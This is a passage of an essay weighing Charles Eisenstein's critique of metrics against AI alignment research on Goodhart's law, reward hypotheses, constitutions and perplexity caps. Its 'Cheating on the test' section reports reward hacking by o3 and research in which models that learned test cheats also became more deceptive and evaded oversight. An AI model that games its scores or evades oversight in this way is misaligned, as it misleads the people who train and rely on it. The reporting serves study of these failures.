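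In practice, the decline depends on what else is in the training data. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a fixed stock of real images delayed it, while enough fresh real images in every generation prevented it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old data with synthetic data to keeping all the old data and adding the synthetic data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, but with accumulation the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value (π²/6), however many generations follow. Their experiments with language and image models pointed the same way.

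Eisenstein accurately reported that models need fresh data. In a later essay he added, citing a *New York Times* article, that mixing old data with new output only slows the decline. That is too pessimistic where developers keep the original data and add new data to it. He is right that a closed loop degrades, but the outside correction doesn't have to come from people or nature. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that models can keep learning from synthetic data if something reliable enough picks out the good examples, and a checking program can do that for mathematical proofs.

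He also applies the lesson to culture, complaining of "movies about toys based on movies based on comic books". The joke is good and perhaps fair, but the experiments aren't evidence about Hollywood, where the loop is not closed because audiences and writers have lives outside the cinema. Contamination of the public record is a more practical worry. In a mock business plan for a typewriter factory, Eisenstein retells how Google's Gemini invented a series of scandals about the journalist Matt Taibbi, with plausible titles for articles Taibbi never wrote. Text like that can enter the next model's training data, and it can mislead readers even if that model turns out well.

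### What efficiency leaves out

*Machines Will Not Replace Us*, the sequel to the typewriter essay, probably from 2024, contains his most careful argument linking AI to measurement. Efficiency means output per hour or per dollar, so the output must be countable, and efficiency "tells us nothing about results we cannot quantify or measure." An AI can produce millions of poems in a few minutes, but that rate doesn't show whether anyone needed them. By the same standard, Eisenstein's wealthy friend is wasting his time when he makes breakfast for his grandfather every day, drives it to the nursing home and feeds it to him.

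This is correct about the word, but it doesn't show that efficiency does harm. Someone who saves an hour with a machine can spend that hour at the nursing home. To support the displacement claim, Eisenstein has to explain why the saved hour goes elsewhere. He argues that because banks create money as interest-bearing debt, the economy has to keep growing, and the time goes into more production. His argument therefore depends as much on his economics as on anything about AI.

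Eisenstein thinks mass unemployment is avoidable if society learns to value the things people will always need that machines can't provide, but it is less clear who would pay for them. If customers pay a premium for human care or handmade hats, that work acquires a price, and the measuring he objects to starts again. If they don't, the work may be beautiful but it will not replace a lost wage. He describes the title as a "declaration" rather than a "prediction."

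### The original alignment problem

*Intelligence in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* dates from around 2025, since Eisenstein places himself ninety years after Walter Benjamin's 1935 essay on mechanically reproduced art. Among other topics, it discusses the loss of skills that people hand over to machines. Eisenstein asked ChatGPT for an essay in his own style and got something like the work of a smart teenager. He wondered whether the machine had reproduced his habit of applying the same few ideas to every topic, among them "the cult of quantity".

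Eisenstein argues that a model is bound to be orthodox because it reproduces the patterns that prevail in its training data. Some of his examples weaken the point. He is alarmed that chatbots won't bring up cold fusion or water memory unless asked, but the poor evidence for both is a good reason to leave them out. And a model that invents a new mathematical construction has done more than repeat the prevailing view.

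Eisenstein addresses measurement most directly when he discusses AI in charge of production and government. Symbols begin as stand-ins for something real, but by his account money and carbon figures have become detached from what they represented. He fears that an AI running an economy or a government by itself would pursue "success metrics" that may no longer track how people or ecosystems are faring. People already make this mistake, but an official who closes a village clinic to meet a target may at least hear from the villagers. An autonomous system could keep pursuing the number even if nobody still believed in it.

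AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems pursue what people intend or what is good for them. Eisenstein calls the difficulty "the latest iteration of the original alignment problem of symbolic culture". He reasons that every society that uses words, money and categories has had to stop them drifting away from what they stand for, so alignment isn't merely a technical problem. The comparison is useful because engineers who give a machine a bad proxy have often inherited it from an institution that already used it. But it doesn't show that technical work is secondary, since a society with excellent values would still have to work out how to make machines follow them.

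His remedy is milder than the 2019 talk suggests. He says people can keep using metrics as long as they "connect them repeatedly to the reality they represent". His example is a hill in Taiwan, where he leaned against the bedrock to ask permission to climb. He felt the rock consent, but decided not to go to the top. A government couldn't adopt that as a procedure. More usefully, he also says that a society loses touch with reality when it shuts out its dissidents and the people it exploits or locks away. A government could act on that by asking the people a metric describes whether it still means what it used to. He doesn't say who would ask, how often, or whether the answers could override the metric.

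### Is anyone there?

In his two-part essay on virtual intelligence, Eisenstein shifts his emphasis from what AI can do to what it is. *Virtual Intelligence* begins with live music, returning to the paid concert in *Sacred Economics* and the point about the singer. In *Virtual Intelligence Part 2*, he grants that language models "have equaled and exceeded human cognition in many realms" and often surpass him in clarity and organization. But he calls AI "a calculator", with no inner experience of understanding. As evidence, he says that protein-folding AI has nothing in its design that encodes basic physics. This is inaccurate for AlphaFold 2, the best-known such system. Its designers built in knowledge of protein geometry and penalized impossible structures during training.

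His main concern is companionship. He had already written that chatbots relieve the need for intimacy "only temporarily". He now adds that the user eventually realizes nobody was laughing at the jokes, "and so, the loneliness deepens." He also warns that a model trained to be agreeable can lead a vulnerable person into delusion, because it has no feelings or senses of its own to interrupt the conversation.

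The prediction about loneliness is at least partly testable. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by voice for four weeks, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Two results offer some support for Eisenstein's view. Voice seemed to ease loneliness better than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, though they also tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally.

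The trial does not confirm his claim, because no group went without a chatbot. The people who used it most were also lonelier and saw less of other people, but they chose how long to talk. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* similarly cautions that the chatbot may have made the users who had the most emotional conversations lonelier, or lonely people may have been drawn to it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that talking to a companion chatbot consistently reduced loneliness over a week. A week is hardly long enough for disillusionment, but neither it nor the trial shows the steady descent he describes, though this may happen to a minority of people.

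Eisenstein has another argument that doesn't depend on how users feel. He imagines a philosopher asking why it matters whether a friend really cares, if the imitation is perfect and nobody ever finds out. He answers that it is irrational to mind, but that he minds anyway. He concedes too much, because most people want to be loved as well as to feel loved, and that isn't irrational. They would think a man badly off if his wife had only pretended to love him for thirty years, even if he died happy and never knew.

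This argument requires that the machine feels nothing. Eisenstein mostly bases this claim on his view that understanding grows out of a body and its senses, but he is not quite consistent about it. In *The Staggering Implications of Non-Deterministic AI (Part 1)*, written before the essay in which he calls AI a calculator, he describes friends who believe they have reached "transdimensional entities" through chatbots. At first he took their experiences for psychotic breaks, and he still thinks some of them are, but he suspects that "something uncanny" is also going on.

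## Does the argument hold for the goals given to machines?

Eisenstein warns that an AI running an economy could keep pursuing success metrics that no longer reflect how people are faring, but he gives no technical account of how a machine acquires a goal. Testing his warning means applying his claims to work by computer scientists, economists and philosophers who were studying other questions.

Once a large language model can predict text, developers put it through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training shifts it toward whatever earned more reward. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. The reward can come from people who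 compare two answers. Usually a second model learns to predict their choices and then scores far more answers than they could read. For code and mathematics, a program can check the result. An AI model can also judge answers against written principles. In each case, the training process receives a number and reinforces the behaviors that raised it, but the trained model need not have that number as a goal.

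### When the proxy stops helping

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways that optimizing for a measure can go wrong, which school tests can illustrate. The pupil with the top score was probably lucky as well as able. Scores may track learning among ordinary pupils but not among those who have only drilled for the test. Neat handwriting may go with good marks without causing them, in which case handwriting lessons won't help. Pupils can also raise their scores by cheating.

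Strathern's wording is a little too strong, because pursuing a proxy often does good for a while. Suppose a clinic has 100 hours of staff time and spends x hours on appointments, which its managers count, and y hours on follow-up calls, which nobody counts. If the true value of its work is √x + √y, each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. With 10 hours of appointments and 90 of calls, the value is 12.65. Managers who push for more appointments raise it to 14.14 at 50 hours, the best possible split. Beyond that the value falls, returning to 12.65 at 90 hours and reaching 10 at 100. The number of appointments rises throughout, so managers who watch only that number can't tell when to stop.

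Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. She gives a robot a fixed goal that covers only some of the attributes and leaves it running. If two conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes her overall utility below any given level, whichever attributes the goal covers and whatever search method the robot uses. The first condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one neglected attribute can fall a very long way.

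The clinic does not meet the second condition, because the number of calls cannot go below zero and the value never drops below 10. If the value depended on the logarithm of the number of calls, it would fall without limit as calls approached zero. How much harm a proxy does therefore depends heavily on whether people can do without what it leaves out.

This model is good support for the displacement claim. The support does not depend on the irreducibility claim, because every attribute in the model is an ordinary quantity and the person's utility is a number too. The damage comes from leaving something out and then optimizing without limit. The model also supports Eisenstein's position against those who would answer every bad measure by measuring more, because a longer list of attributes does not remove the danger if any attribute that matters is still missing.

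Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two fixes. The first is for the robot to hold everything outside its goal constant, though they concede that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things. The second is for the person to keep revising the goal, choosing for each short period the attributes that matter most to her at that point. The clinic's managers would ask for appointments until about 50 hours and then stop. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up, each period leaves her better off. This is close to Eisenstein's advice to keep reconnecting metrics with what they represent, but it adds a limit on how fast the robot changes the world. However, the model assumes that the person always knows how much she cares about each attribute, and a distant government tends not to have that knowledge.

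*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such gaps are normal. No contract covers every situation, so employees fill the gaps using a shared sense of what their community considers wrong. A robot's reward has gaps too, but the robot lacks this sense unless somebody builds it in.

Money as a universal aim also has a parallel in this research. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a reward that gives a little credit for reaching a useful stage on the way to the real goal. Suppose the goal pays 100 but each trip to it takes 1,000 steps, while waiting at the useful stage pays 5 per step. An agent that keeps completing the trip averages 0.1 per step, so it earns far more by staying at the useful stage and never finishing, even though the designer valued the goal twenty times as highly as a step of waiting. Someone who puts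 off every plan until they have enough money may be making the same mistake, though a person can notice it.

### Cheating on the test

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported how often OpenAI's o3 model did this. In a set of AI research tasks where the model could see how METR would score it, METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 percent. In a larger set of mostly software tasks, where the scoring was usually hidden, it found 8 cases in 1,087 runs. One task was to make a training script faster, and the model cheated in all 21 runs. METR asked the model ten times whether such behavior fitted what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

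Those answers matter for Eisenstein's argument because he tends to explain the failures of metrics by saying that the symbols left out something real. Here the symbols included the intended goal, since the model could describe it correctly, but the training had rewarded something else. The case is closer to the factories that made extra waste gas to earn carbon credits than to the lost traditions of a flooded village.

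*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat, and on tests unrelated to coding it also became more likely to deceive people and evade oversight. The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. The reward was the same in both cases, but its effect on the model depended on how the instructions described cheating, so the score by itself cannot explain the harm.

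Such cheats are a practical problem in training. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic uses several thousand reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### Does one number make unlike things alike?

Eisenstein's interchangeability claim conflicts with the standard theory of utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. In that theory, things can share a scale without being alike. Suppose a woman assigns 10 to an evening with her brother, 6 to a concert and 0 to staying in. The 6 means that she is indifferent between the concert for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of seeing her brother and a 40 percent chance of staying in. It does not mean that the concert resembles the evening with her brother, or contains six tenths of whatever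 she values in it. She could equally use 110, 106 and 100, because only the ratios of the gaps between the numbers matter.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** she can rank any two options or call them equal.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
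- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into two gambles, at the same odds, does not change which she prefers.

Eisenstein could object to continuity, since it means she would accept some tiny risk to her brother for the sake of a concert. People take this kind of risk whenever they drive a relative into town for an evening out, though accepting it sounds cold.

Eisenstein's worry has more force when someone adds scores together. If a reward is the sum of a mark for accuracy and a mark for friendliness, an answer that loses two points for accuracy and gains three for friendliness gets a higher reward. The designer may never have thought that friendliness makes up for inaccuracy, but the training treats a point of one as equal to a point of the other. Unlike utility theory, which only describes trade-offs that a person already accepts, this kind of reward imposes them.

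Many researchers in reinforcement learning assume that one number is enough. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. It must meet the four conditions above and a fifth concerning time. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same first step t before each. If u stands for utility, the fifth condition says that

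u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ is a number, never negative, that may depend on the step but not on the futures. The first step can shrink or stretch the difference between the futures but cannot reverse it.

Ordinary preferences can easily break this condition. Someone may prefer going to the beach over visiting an aunt, but prefer the visit after promising the aunt they would come. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the present situation cannot express some tasks. One example is a robot that must turn the same way at every junction, either always left or always right. For both policies to earn the maximum reward, left and right must be equally good at each junction, so a robot that mixes them also earns the maximum. Designers can often fix such cases by letting the reward also depend on the past, such as the promise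 or the earlier turns. Like the sea otter's effect on carbon, the value of a turn depends on its context, and more information can capture that dependence.

Completeness is harder to repair. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have argued that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equally good either. Someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist might, after long thought, find neither career better. If the two were equally good, another $1,000 a year for the lawyer should make law the better choice, but she still finds neither better. One reply is that a true ranking exists and she doesn't know it, as she might not know which of two distant hills is higher. That is plausible if she has tried neither career, but less so if she has spent ten years in each and still can't rank them.

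If such gaps are real, no single reward can represent her values, but several numbers might, provided that one option counts as better only if it scores higher on all of them. The philosophical case therefore supports Eisenstein's doubt that a life has one aim, but it does not establish that some values cannot be represented by numbers at all. Training on human ratings can hide the gaps, because a rater who must choose between two answers will pick one, and that choice is recorded as a preference that perhaps nobody had.

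### Judgment and "enough"

In January 2026, Anthropic tried to rely less on simple rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with "cultivating good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually", though it grants that rules have benefits, such as being more transparent in advance. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to cope with new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. Anthropic is trying to supply what employees bring to an incomplete contract, and Eisenstein might welcome the attempt.

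Training still relies on numbers, however. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. A ranking has to become some kind of score before it can change a model, and the model then shifts toward the responses the judge ranks highly. If the judge favors answers that sound thoughtful, the model could learn to sound thoughtful without being so. The written principles still help, because they cover far more than a single test and people can read, debate and change them. The constitution also keeps a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. These limits are not interchangeable with other goods, because no amount of usefulness elsewhere can justify crossing them.

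*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes extending that idea to the economy. It recommends satisficing, which it defines as meeting several thresholds at once "without pursuing any single objective to the extreme". Under this definition, exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another. Its model is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram with a floor of basic social needs and a ceiling of planetary limits.

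Thresholds work well at the clinic. If its managers require at least 40 hours of appointments and at least 40 of calls, the value cannot fall below 14.07, against a best possible 14.14. They need to know only whether there are enough calls, which is easier to find out than exactly how much each call is worth. But they do have to check the calls, because with a threshold for appointments alone, a clinic could spend all 100 hours on appointments and still pass. Thresholds also encourage people to aim for them, as the waste-gas factories did when they kept their ratios at the cap. If the clinic loses half its staff, it cannot meet both thresholds, so somebody has to make the trade-off they were supposed to prevent.

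### A speed limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, which AI companies would apply to themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. If a model typically gives a probability of one in eight to the piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

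Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

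Kaplan replied on December 4 with three objections. The first is an omission: perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning and so misses everything that stage adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
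| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap on loss would have ruled out GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Ivanov similarly found, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier. If the same is true at the leading labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

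Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd but clear example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect subtler versions to be harder to catch. The third objection is a case of displacement, because labs that may not improve the first stage of training will put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

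Eisenstein could have predicted much of this, including Kaplan's remedy, which is the "measure more" reply again. Kaplan wants labs to track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors in the labs, where they could ask questions that no index covers. The part of the omission claim about interests fits this case less well. OpenAI has a commercial stake in which number the industry adopts, but Pachocki himself listed the neglect of later training among the proposal's weaknesses.

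Larsen and his colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, still support the cap because a number is concrete and, they think, harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe. They expect that auditors would notice gross cheating and that labs could then amend the standard, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model implies they should. They argue that the cap is incomplete because it misses some progress, but that it would be harmful only if it crowded out better rules. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force, and that a lab which then broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

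OpenAI adds that without shared rules, cautious labs fall behind the others. Eisenstein's preferred safeguards, such as listening to dissidents and to the people a policy affects, can show that a limit is in the wrong place, but rival companies can't use them to confirm that each is keeping its word. The companies need something an outsider can check, and someone to check it. Larsen and his colleagues offer their support only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and OpenAI has not named one.
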